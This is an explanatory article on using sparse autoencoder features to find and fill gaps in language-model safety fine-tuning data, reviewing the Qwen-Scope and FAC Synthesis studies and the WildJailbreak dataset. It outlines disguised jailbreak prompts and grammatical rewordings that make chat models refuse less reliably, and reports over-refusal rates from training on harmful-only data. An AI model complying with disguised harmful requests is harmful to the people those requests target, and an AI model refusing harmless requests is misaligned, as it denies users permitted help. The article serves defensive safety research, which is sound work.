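# Using sparse autoencoder features to build safety training data

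## Safety fine-tuning data and sparse autoencoders

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Any set of training examples leaves things out. Two 2026 papers, *Qwen-Scope* by the Qwen Team and *Less is Enough* by Li, Wu and colleagues, describe a way to find these gaps with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which respond to recognisable kinds of unsafe content. If no training example activates a given feature, the developer looks for examples that do, or has a language model write them. The method in *Less is Enough* is called FAC Synthesis.

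### Teaching a model to refuse

Before fine-tuning comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. That yields a base model, good at continuing text and unreliable as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning carries on the training with pairs: a prompt $x$ and the response $y$ that the developer wants. The training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

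$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which amounts to making each token of the wanted response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In safety data the wanted response to a harmful prompt is a refusal, and the wanted response to a harmless prompt is a normal, helpful answer.

Although the model already answers harmless questions, the harmless half of the data keeps it from learning to refuse anything that sounds alarming. If every alarming prompt in the data ended in a refusal, that rule would fit all the examples. Evaluators therefore track two error rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so the two rates need to be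 read together.

Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, measured what happens when safety data contains no harmless prompts. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters on general instruction data, with and without safety examples, and tested it on harmful and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals). Without safety data, the model complied with 71.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.8% of the harmless ones. With safety data made up only of harmful prompts, it complied with 0.2% of the harmful prompts but refused 54.4% of the harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts to the safety data cut those refusals to 1.6%, while compliance with harmful prompts rose to 1.7%.

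The damage showed up mainly on disguised prompts. The model trained without the harmless half refused 10.0% of plainly worded harmless questions that merely sound unsafe, while the model trained with it refused 8.8%. The disguised test prompts were also generated by the same process as the training prompts, which makes the low rates look better than they should. The model trained on both halves still complied 14.0% of the time on a separate set of human-written jailbreak templates. All these rates come from automatic judges, a classifier for compliance and GPT-4 for refusals, so they include the judges' mistakes.

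### WildJailbreak

The safety examples in that experiment came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompt-response pairs that Jiang and colleagues built and released. It has four types of prompt. The Qwen Team later used it as their source of safety data.

| Type | Pairs | Wanted response | An example, in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | Refusal | A request for a list of undercover agents working abroad |
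| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | Help | How to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Refusal | A supposed memory-research project wants a named woman's therapy records filled in |
| Disguised, harmless | 78,706 | Help | A role-play in coded language about why left-handed people face bias at work |

GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts, including harmless ones that shared keywords or sensitive subjects with the harmful ones, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B then rewrote direct prompts in a roundabout form to create the disguised types, and each harmful rewrite kept the refusal paired with its direct version. Training required both direct and disguised examples. A model trained only on direct prompts still complied with 57.5% of disguised harmful requests. After training only on disguised prompts, attacks succeeded on 20.8% of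 the direct requests in HarmBench, a public test set, compared with 3.1% after training on all four types.

To get variety, the team had GPT-4 write the direct harmful prompts under 13 risk categories, or about 3,850 prompts per category if spread evenly. But people choose such categories in advance, and a model writing examples for them will probably start with the obvious ones. A category like fraud could fill up with phishing emails and contain nothing about forged cargo papers, and the prompt count would not show the gap. The Qwen Team start from this concern. They argue that data built from broad human-made categories can miss rare kinds of unsafe behaviour, and that fine-tuning then improves refusal mainly for the cases already in the data. Collecting more prompts at random fixes this slowly, because rare requests are rare in the new sample too. Measuring how varied the wording is doesn't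 help much either because, as Li and colleagues point out, such measures pick up linguistic variation that may be unrelated to the task. A developer would like to compare the dataset with a list of the kinds of content that the model itself distinguishes, and a sparse autoencoder supplies a candidate for that list.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond in several unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from one explanation for this, that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The model can then represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost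 at right angles to one another. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to try to recover those directions.

It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes $n$ feature activations from it, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

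The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ come out of training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. The set of all features is the SAE's dictionary.

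With so many features to spare, a network could rebuild $x$ in countless ways that nobody could interpret. Training has to make it use few features at a time. The older way adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up all the feature activations and charges $\lambda$ per unit. Li and colleagues use this form. The Qwen Team use the other common design, top-k, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and needs only the reconstruction loss:

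$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

A toy example shows the difference. The activation vector $x = (1.3, 1.6)$ has two entries, and the dictionary has four features with invented meanings. The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in Li and colleagues' work.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | After top-k with k = 1 |
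|---|---|---|---|
| 1, locks | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2, theft | (0, 1) | 1.60 | 0 |
| 3, burglary | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 4, cookery | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.08 | 0 |

Top-k keeps only feature 3. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 2.06 to get (1.236, 1.648), which is very close to the original, with a squared error of 0.0064.

If the penalty replaces top-k, with $\lambda = 0.4$, features 1 and 2 can still rebuild $x$ exactly at activations of 1.3 and 1.6, but their penalty is 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.16. Feature 3 at 2.06 has a reconstruction error of 0.0064 and a penalty of 0.824, a total of about 0.83, so the penalty favours the single, more specific feature. It also has the unwanted effect of shrinking every activation towards zero. Lowering feature 3's activation to 1.86 reduces the total to about 0.79, even though the reconstruction is less accurate. Gao and colleagues give this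 shrinkage as one reason for preferring top-k, along with the convenience of setting the number of active features directly. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopts top-k for the same reasons.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Many features in the larger SAEs, including roughly 65% of those in the largest, were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct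 the remaining error. The Qwen Team add the same kind of term and report negligible numbers of dead features in almost all their SAEs.

An SAE computes feature activations for each token, but a training example is a whole text. Both 2026 studies therefore count a feature as active in a text if its activation exceeds a set threshold at any token.

### From a feature to a description

Training an SAE produces unlabeled feature directions. Researchers can find out what a feature responds to by reading passages that activate it, but there are far too many features for people to read, so they use a language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 short passages that activate it, with the relevant tokens marked and their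 activations listed, and asked for a short description. Another model then used the description to predict which passages in a mixed set activate the feature. Poor predictions mean that the description is poor or the feature has no simple meaning. The researchers estimated that describing a million features would cost about $200.

Li and colleagues describe each feature using the ten text spans that activate it most. For one feature, these spans were questions about whom to rob and which bank or house to pick, and GPT-4o mini summarised them as inquiries about robbery and burglary. For another, all ten spans were the single word "According", and the summary was simply a description of that repetition. Most features in a dictionary are unrelated to safety, so somebody has to sort them by their descriptions before using them.

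The description of a feature depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples gives clear descriptions that miss part of what activates the feature, while examples drawn evenly from all strengths can give descriptions too vague to be useful. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that shows why. Its strongest activations were nearly all mentions of the bridge, but its weak ones included other landmarks. A description written from the top passages may therefore be wrong about a text that only just crosses the activation threshold. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tries to improve descriptions by training a model to write them with feedback from the feature's own activations, and compares its output with descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

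### A concept without a refusal

The Qwen Team argues that a model's features can point to gaps in its safety training because the model learned many harmful concepts in pretraining, and fine-tuning has connected only some of them to refusal. The team draws on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the Qwen Team reports it, post-training links a concept of harmful content that the model already has to a behavior, rather than creating refusal from nothing. If this is right, a feature that responds to some kind of harmful request but that no safety example activates marks a place where the link may be missing, and a few examples might be enough to supply it.

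*Base LLMs refuse too* presents evidence that base models already have some ability to refuse before any fine-tuning, so the concept and the refusal aren't wholly separate even then. The same work builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's activations can switch refusals on or off. If refusal depends on one general representation of harm, a model might refuse a kind of request that its training data never included, and adding examples of that request would help little. The method helps only where a specific concept isn't connected to the general one. Finding a feature for a concept doesn't show whether that connection exists. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and for dangerous content, warn against reading much into their existence, since being able to represent lies is different from lying.

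### The two studies

*Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026 by the team that develops the Qwen models, is mainly a release of tools. It provides 14 groups of top-k SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, covering every layer, with either 50 or 100 features active per token. The team tried several uses for them, including writing safety data. For this, they used Qwen3-8B and an SAE with about 65,000 features on its layer 30. They trained this SAE on the base model, using pretraining data, which fits their aim of finding concepts that predate any safety training.

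Li, Wu and their colleagues, at the University of Georgia and other universities, released FAC (Feature Activation Coverage) Synthesis in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, the same year. The study uses LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Its aim is broader than safety, and it covers four tasks: toxicity detection, reward modelling (predicting which answers people prefer), behaviour steering and instruction following. Toxicity detection is the most relevant task here, but a model that recognises a toxic request won't necessarily refuse it, so the evidence on refusal has to come from the Qwen Team.

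### Data, steering and weights

Both studies use features to choose training examples. Features have other uses in safety work, and results from one use don't carry over to another. The best known of these other uses is steering, which changes the model's activations while it generates text. Steering replaces an activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team stopped a model from switching to Chinese partway through an English answer by suppressing a single feature. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only while the intervention continues.

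Other methods use features in the training itself. In a different experiment on unwanted language switching, the Qwen Team added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that applies when a language's features rise above their usual level in text of other languages. This cut the switching by more than half in most settings. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the directions of safety-related features to initialise LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices trained in place of the full weights. They report safety rates of up to 99.6% while updating 0.2% of the parameters.

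Sparse autoencoder features can be used to select examples for a safety dataset without changing the fine-tuning procedure. Because the dataset is text, a person can read it, remove bad examples, or use it to train a different model. However, this approach gives less control over what the model learns. The fine-tuning loss does not refer to the feature that an example was meant for, so the model may learn to refuse that example from some other cue in the wording.

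## Safety-relevant features and the ones a dataset misses

To find the gaps in a safety dataset, a developer first has to decide when a text counts as activating a feature and which features matter for safety. The two main studies use similar criteria for both, but small differences in those criteria change which features count as missing.

### When a feature fires

Counting a feature as active in a text, or as firing on it, comes down to one formula in *Qwen-Scope*, for feature $f$ and training example $i$:

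$$h_{i,f} = \mathbf{1}\left[\max_t a_{i,t,f} > \epsilon\right]$$

Here $a_{i,t,f}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$, $\epsilon$ is the threshold, and $h_{i,f}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robbery feature has an activation of 2.3 on "rob" in "Which house should I rob?" and 0 on every other token. The maximum is 2.3, so the feature fires if $\epsilon$ is below 2.3. The Qwen Team look only at the prompt, so an example that mentions robbery only in the refusal wouldn't count.

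They set the threshold to 0, but because of top-k, a feature fires only if it is among the 50 or 100 strongest at some token. A long prompt still gives features many chances to fire. With 50 active features per token, a 100-token prompt has 5,000 places for a feature to appear, and the dictionary has about 65,000 features. The same features fill many of those places, but some will probably go to features that have little to do with the prompt's subject.

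Li and colleagues use the same rule, also with a default threshold of 0. They skip the fixed tokens that open every conversation in the model's chat format, so the result depends on what the user wrote. They write their SAE's training loss with the L1 penalty but also apply top-k, keeping the 20 largest activations at each token.

### Three tests of relevance

A developer can identify safety-relevant features by how often they fire on harmful text, by their descriptions, or by what happens when someone changes them.

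The frequency test needs a set of texts that people have labelled harmful or clean. *Qwen-Scope* scores each feature by the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta_f = \Pr(h_{i,f}=1 \mid \text{harmful}) - \Pr(h_{i,f}=1 \mid \text{clean})$$

A feature that fires on 60% of harmful texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.55, the difference between the two rates. The Qwen Team use this score to choose features for a toxicity classifier, with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each language.

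This scoring method works well for common kinds of harm and badly for rare ones. If a feature for forged cargo papers fires on two of the 2,000 toxic texts and on none of the clean ones, it scores only 0.001. A feature that fires on none of the harmful texts can't score above zero. A developer who uses the seed data as the labelled set will therefore never find features that don't fire on any of its harmful examples, so the labelled texts have to come from another source.

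For choosing what data to write, both studies rely on descriptions instead. In *Qwen-Scope*, a language model acting as a judge reads each feature's description and gives it a score $s_f$ between 0 and 1 for how useful the behaviour would be in safety fine-tuning. The features that reach a confidence threshold $\tau$ form the target inventory:

$$\mathcal{T} = \{ f : s_f \ge \tau \}$$

Li and colleagues have GPT-4o mini judge each feature as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and they keep every feature not labeled "No". The annotating model can answer "Cannot Tell" when it finds no pattern in a feature's top passages, and it checks its own summary against those passages in a separate query. For the toxicity task, the judge is told not to "be too mean" and is given a list of what counts as toxic intent: violent and non-violent crimes, sex crimes, defamation, violations of intellectual property,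 requests for private information, demeaning people for who they are, self-harm, and erotica.

This list brings back some of the problem that features were supposed to solve, because the candidates come from the SAE but are still judged against categories that people wrote in advance. The list has no item for misinformation, for example, so the judge might well reject a feature for false health claims. A developer can add a missing category, but has to think of it first.

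The third, causal test uses steering to check whether changing a feature changes what the model does. The behaviour has to be specified, because many features have strong effects that are irrelevant to safety. For example, when the Qwen Team strengthened one feature, the model continued a modern Chinese story in a classical style. For safety data, the relevant effect would be on whether the model refuses.

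A causal test is probably the most rigorous of the three for finding the features that control refusal. But the argument for filling gaps is that some harmful concepts aren't yet connected to refusal. Strengthening a feature for one of these concepts might make the model talk about the subject more without making it refuse. The feature would then fail the causal test, even though the developer wants to find it. Neither study uses a causal test to choose its targets.

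### Where the tests disagree

The feature for forged cargo papers passes the description test but nearly fails the frequency test because it's rare. A feature can also pass the frequency test and fail the description test when the harmful and clean texts differ in something besides harm. In the toxicity data that Li and colleagues use, the safe queries come from a collection about helpfulness and the toxic ones from a collection of deliberate attacks on a model. If the attackers tended to write short, blunt questions, a feature for short questions would fire more often on the toxic half. A judge reading its description would correctly reject it, since the difference comes from how the dataset was put together.

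The Qwen Team found features that pass the causal test but aren't specific to the bad behaviour. They were looking for features behind endless repetition, a fault in which a model gets stuck producing the same text. Suppressing the features they found reduced the repetition, and strengthening them made normal answers repetitive. But the same features were also highly active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test, although the team had expected harmless repetition to have separate features. They decided against training the model to keep these features' activations low, since that could have damaged its ability to repeat things when it should.

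Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found something similar for refusal. In a small chat model, they strengthened a feature whose published description is purely about the grammatical form of a request, and the model then refused harmful requests it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features also produced some refusals, though far fewer, so the result of a causal test means little without this comparison. A judge that saw only the grammatical feature's description would probably label the feature irrelevant, because the description doesn't mention harm.

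### Two definitions of a missing feature

In *Qwen-Scope*, a missing feature is any feature in the target inventory that no example in the seed data fires:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{miss}} = \{ f \in \mathcal{T} : h_{i,f} = 0 \text{ for every } i \in D_{\text{seed}} \}$$

A feature comes off the list if even one example activates it, however weakly. The Qwen Team describe this as a first estimate and suggest also targeting features that only a few examples activate, if there's enough budget.

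Li and colleagues add a condition. They take a larger corpus, the anchor data, to represent the task, and count a feature as missing only if it fires somewhere in that corpus:

$$F_{\text{miss}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{seed}}$$

The first set on the right contains the relevant features that fire on at least one example in the anchor data, and the second contains those that fire on at least one example in the seed data. The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second".

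An example with five invented features shows how the definitions differ. The firing threshold is 0, and for simplicity the same judge selects the relevant features for both definitions.

| Feature | Relevant? | Highest activation in seed data | Highest activation in anchor data | Missing by the seed-only definition | Missing by the anchor definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Yes | 2.1 | 3.0 | No | No |
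| Selling drugs | Yes | 0 | 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Forged cargo papers | Yes | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Cheating in exams | Yes | 0.3 | 1.9 | No | No |
| Calendar dates | No | 0 | 2.4 | No | No |

Both definitions exclude the feature for calendar dates, which isn't relevant to safety, and include the one for selling drugs. They differ on the feature for forged cargo papers, because nothing in either dataset activates it.

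They also respond differently to a stricter threshold:

| Threshold | Missing by the seed-only definition | Missing by the anchor definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drugs, cargo papers | Drugs |
| 0.5 | Drugs, cargo papers, exams | Drugs, exams |
| 2 | Drugs, cargo papers, exams | None |

As the threshold rises, fewer features fire on the seed data, so the seed-only list can only grow. The anchor list can grow or shrink, because fewer features also fire on the anchor data. At a threshold of 2, the anchor list is empty, even though the seed data hasn't improved.

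Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 4 on the toxicity task. In practice, higher thresholds gave a shorter anchor list and fewer missing features. Between 1 and 2, the number of missing features was almost constant, but the classifier trained on the resulting data improved, which they attributed to stricter filtering of weak and noisy activations. At 4, the anchor list was too short and the classifier got worse.

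The better definition depends on what a feature like forged cargo papers represents. It might represent a real but rare kind of request, which the method is meant to catch. Or it might respond to customs regulations or crime novels and never fire on anything a user would type. The Qwen Team's SAE learned from pretraining data, so some of its features could easily be of the second kind. The anchor condition removes those features and ensures that every feature on the list comes with at least one real passage that makes it fire.

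However, anchor data has gaps too. For toxicity, Li and colleagues' anchor was a sample of 8,637 examples from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. If a type of request makes up 1 in 20,000 of the source, a random sample of that size has only about a 35% chance of including even one. The rarest requests are therefore the most likely to be missing from both the seed data and the anchor data, in which case the anchor definition can't list them. A developer worried about rare harms would probably do better to start with the seed-only list and have someone read the doubtful entries.

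The seed data can also be a sample. The Qwen Team took some examples of each type from WildJailbreak and used them to look for gaps in a much larger pool. A feature missing from the sample may still fire on other examples in the pool.

So the number of missing features depends on more than the dataset. Li and colleagues found 214 for toxicity detection, 312 for reward modelling and 2,004 for instruction following, using different anchor data for each. For the two behaviours in their steering task, they found 5 and 7. Their appendix describes the set they compared with the anchor as a synthetic dataset initialised from the seed, so these counts don't refer to the original seed examples alone. Of their three models, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the most missing toxicity features. They attribute this to its weaker safety training, but each model also has its own dictionary, which could explain some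 of the difference. Under either definition, the list can't include a concept that the dictionary never learned.

### Gaps that the definitions hide

Under both definitions, a feature is covered if any example activates it, whatever that example teaches the model. Suppose the only example that activates a feature for poison is a harmless question about what to do when a dog has eaten rat poison, paired with a helpful answer. The feature counts as covered, but the dataset contains no refusals about poison. This is a realistic concern for WildJailbreak, because some of its harmless prompts share keywords with harmful ones.

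Checking the harmful and harmless examples separately would reveal the problem:

| Do harmful examples fire it? | Do harmless examples fire it? | What the data shows for this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both when to refuse and when to help |
| Yes | No | Only refusals, so the model may refuse harmless requests too |
| No | Yes | Only help, and the feature still counts as covered |
| No | No | Nothing |

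Only features in the last row can count as missing. The two middle rows contain partial gaps, which a developer can find with the same firing formula and the dataset's existing labels.

A feature can also look covered because of an incidental word. A prompt about writing a phishing email might use the word "steal" and weakly activate the robbery feature. The disguised prompts in WildJailbreak are particularly likely to cause such matches because their cover stories contain so much unrelated material. Raising the activation threshold removes some accidental matches but not all, since an incidental word can activate a feature strongly. A higher threshold may also discard real examples that express the concept indirectly. For a small inventory, someone could read the strongest seed example for each feature and check whether it's about the concept.

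Many features respond to both harmful and harmless text on the same subject. Li and colleagues list one feature as relevant to toxicity that is described as being about cheating in tests. Most of its top ten passages fit that description, but two come from a sentence about several users editing the same content at once. Another feature is described as being about drug use and drug selling, but its top passages include a question about the causes of the crack epidemic and a remark about what visitors can legally buy. These are the strongest activations, so weaker ones are likely to be even more mixed.

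When one of these features is missing, the developer can't tell from the list whether the data lacks refusals, helpful answers or both. Writing only refusals for the drug feature could teach the model to refuse history questions. *Qwen-Scope* deals with this by labelling each new prompt harmful or harmless before writing the response, with the stated aim of sharpening the boundary between the two. A shared feature needs both harmful and harmless examples, but a single example of either kind is enough to remove it from the list of missing features.

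The hardest gaps to see are in the grammatical form of requests rather than their topic. Klerings and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in different grammatical forms without changing what they asked for. All 16 chat models they tested refused less reliably in some forms than in the usual one. The models still represented the harm internally, since a simple classifier using their activations told harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in every form. The prompts in three public post-training datasets were heavily skewed towards one form. Training on more varied prompts made refusals much more reliable without reducing general ability.

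A list of missing topic features wouldn't have revealed this gap. Every feature for robbery, drugs and fraud could have fired on the datasets even if nearly all the examples had the same grammatical form. Adding grammar features would help only a little, because each would fire on some example even if most combinations of topic and form were missing. With 200 topics and eight forms, there are 1,600 combinations, but every topic and form feature could fire across just 200 examples, which would contain only an eighth of the combinations. Both definitions check features one at a time, so neither would count the missing combinations as a gap. The same problem could arise with language, tone or conversation length.

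### How reliable the relevance labels are

Because eligibility depends on the features' descriptions, the judge's mistakes carry over into the list of gaps. Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o mini, against human annotators. For each of three tasks, they randomly sampled features the model had selected as relevant and showed two graduate-level annotators the same top passages the model had seen. Each annotator independently marked each feature relevant, irrelevant or unclear. If the two disagreed, the feature was counted as unclear.

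| Task | Both said relevant | Both said irrelevant | Unclear or disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Reward modelling | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Instruction following | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The paper's text gives 100 features per task and an unclear rate of about 5%, but its table gives 200 features and the rates shown here. The 84% for toxicity has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 200 features, or about 7 with 100. Either way, most of the features that the judge accepted seem relevant to people.

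The check doesn't show how many relevant features the judge rejected, because the annotators saw only features it had accepted. That number matters more for finding gaps. Li and colleagues' dictionary has 65,536 features. If the judge had wrongly rejected just 0.5% of them, about 330 relevant features would have been lost, more than the 214 on the whole list of missing toxicity features. People could roughly estimate the rate by labeling a random sample of rejected features, but the sample would have to be large because relevant features are presumably rare among them. The annotators also read the same passages as the judge, those that activated each feature most strongly, so they couldn't have noticed whether a feature behaves differently at lower activations.

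In a second test, Li and colleagues added errors to the annotations for the toxicity task and ran the rest of the method again. In two runs, they flipped 10% or 20% of the relevance labels. In two others, they left the labels alone but corrupted 20% of the feature descriptions, either by cutting them short or by replacing them with descriptions of other, randomly chosen features.

| Errors added | Overlap with the original list of missing features | Coverage of the new data | Classifier score |
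|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.78% | 62.60 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 82.13% | 77.10% | 61.55 |
| 20% of labels flipped | 66.54% | 72.90% | 59.69 |
| 20% of descriptions cut short | 100% | 78.97% | 61.75 |
| 20% of descriptions swapped | 100% | 70.56% | 58.85 |

The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Coverage is the share of relevant features that the generated examples activate. The classifier score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the classifier ranks toxic queries above safe ones.

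Swapping descriptions lowered the score the most, though by less than four points. This makes sense because the generating model then writes examples about the wrong subject, even though the list of missing features stays the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is robust and still better than every rival they tested. The evidence for the second claim is very weak in the worst case, where the score of 58.85 is only 0.02 above that of SynAlign, the best rival method for generating data, and SynAlign's result has a standard deviation of 3.80.

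The 20% label errors also seem to have been milder than they sound. The test appears to have replaced a fifth of the 214 listed features with an equal number of irrelevant ones. Replacing 43 features leaves 171 in common out of 257 distinct features across the two lists, or 66.5%, which matches the reported overlap. Replacing 21 reproduces the figure for 10%. A judge that wrongly accepted 20% of all irrelevant features would probably add far more than 43, since most of the dictionary has nothing to do with toxicity.

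Random errors also do less damage than systematic ones. If a judge misses a fifth of the relevant features at random, most kinds of harm will still have some features left. A real judge is more likely to miss related features together, for example because it doesn't recognise the specialised vocabulary of some type of fraud. The classifier score might hardly change, because its test set has 2,853 user queries, of which about 209 are toxic, and a rare type of fraud may not appear among them. The score also doesn't measure whether a model refuses anything.

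*Qwen-Scope* describes no comparable check of its judge in its account of how it chooses targets, and its later steps can't make up for the lack of one. They test whether a new example activates the intended feature, which can happen even if the feature is irrelevant. It makes sense to set a low bar for eligibility, as Li and colleagues do by keeping the features marked "Maybe", because rejecting a relevant feature leaves no sign in the data, while accepting an irrelevant one mostly wastes a few examples and may be noticed by someone reading the data.

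## Finding existing examples by their features

Before writing new examples for missing features, a developer can use the same firing test that exposed the gap to search for suitable ones in chat logs, in another dataset, or in the part of a safety corpus that the seed sample left out. Features can also help to pick a varied subset of a large dataset, or to find and remove mislabeled examples. These methods all rely on existing text, so they can't supply a kind of request that the existing data lacks.

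### Flagging toxic text

A few features can serve as a simple classifier. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team built one for toxic text in 13 languages, using features from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Of about 5,000 texts per language, half of them toxic, they used 4,000 to choose features by the frequency test and held out 1,000 to test the classifier. The classifier flags a text if any chosen feature fires at any token. It needs no further training, and anyone can trace a flag to the feature and token responsible.

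The team scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that it flags). On English text, both models scored above 0.90 at their best layer. The team tried one, two, five and ten features per layer, and using more than a very small number helped little.

The any-feature rule probably explains this. Suppose each feature fires on 60% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, independently of the others. One feature gives an F1 of 0.73, two give 0.87 and five give 0.89. With ten, the score drops to 0.83 because the rule flags 40% of clean texts.

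The 0.90 slightly overstates performance because the team picked the best layer using the held-out texts. But they found that the layer with the most selective feature on the first 4,000 texts was usually the best or close to it, so a developer could choose a layer without seeing the test results. The method also needs few labels. With 10% of the discovery data, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over the 13 languages.

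Features chosen on English texts detected toxic text well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Transfer was better with the larger model. Combining the best feature from each of several layers helped mainly in the harder languages. A developer with only English labels would therefore miss more toxic text in the languages furthest from English, where safety data may well already be scarcest.

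Half the test texts were toxic, a higher share than in most pools a developer would search. If precision and recall are both 0.9 on such a test, the classifier flags 10% of clean texts. In a pool of 100,000 texts with 1,000 toxic ones, it would flag 900 toxic texts and 9,900 clean ones, so only about one flagged text in twelve would be toxic. The developer would still have almost 90% less to read. The team didn't train an ordinary classifier on the same texts, so the result doesn't show that features are the best tool. Safety data also has to cover harmful requests that contain no toxic language, such as a polite request for forged cargo papers.

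### Searching by description and comparing datasets

Searching by description needs no labelled examples. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who are not the WildJailbreak team, use features as tags in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record each feature's highest activation. The texts can come from people or any other model. A user types a property, and the system finds features with similar descriptions and ranks the texts by how strongly those features fire.

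For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search by overall meaning returned a text about loops, while the feature search returned a text that repeats itself. Similarly, a developer looking for needless refusals would want conversations in which a model refuses rather than articles about refusing.

The researchers tested feature search on six collections of 10,000 texts. They ran 30 to 50 queries on each collection and used a language model to judge relevance. Feature search generally matched or beat the ordinary methods, and it did best on chat responses and other text similar to the SAE's training data. Combining it with the best of the other methods worked better than using either alone.

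Their SAE has a serious drawback for safety work, though, because the company it came from, Goodfire, had removed many of the harmful features. The researchers suggest this may be why only 61,521 of its 65,536 features had descriptions. A search for unsafe requests with this SAE could find none even if the pool contains many.

The same tags can be used to compare two datasets, by subtracting how often each feature fires in one from how often it fires in the other. This finds gaps that the definitions of a missing feature exclude. For example, a feature that fires on 3% of users' prompts but on only one safety example in 10,000 counts as covered, but the subtraction shows that it is much rarer in the safety data. In tests on the outputs of different models, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found larger differences this way than by having a language model read the texts and propose differences, which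 cost two to eight times as much.

Features can also show which properties of a prompt go with which properties of the response. In 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open model, features for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt tended to appear with a feature for "hope" in the response. Many of the maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data. Tulu-3 learned to use the phrase, even in some answers to coding questions. A language model prompted to look for correlations in the same data missed this correlation.

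A similar pattern could do more harm in a safety dataset. If most of the dataset's role-play prompts end in refusals, the model may learn to refuse role-play. Checking which prompt features occur with refusals would reveal this before training.

### Choosing a varied subset

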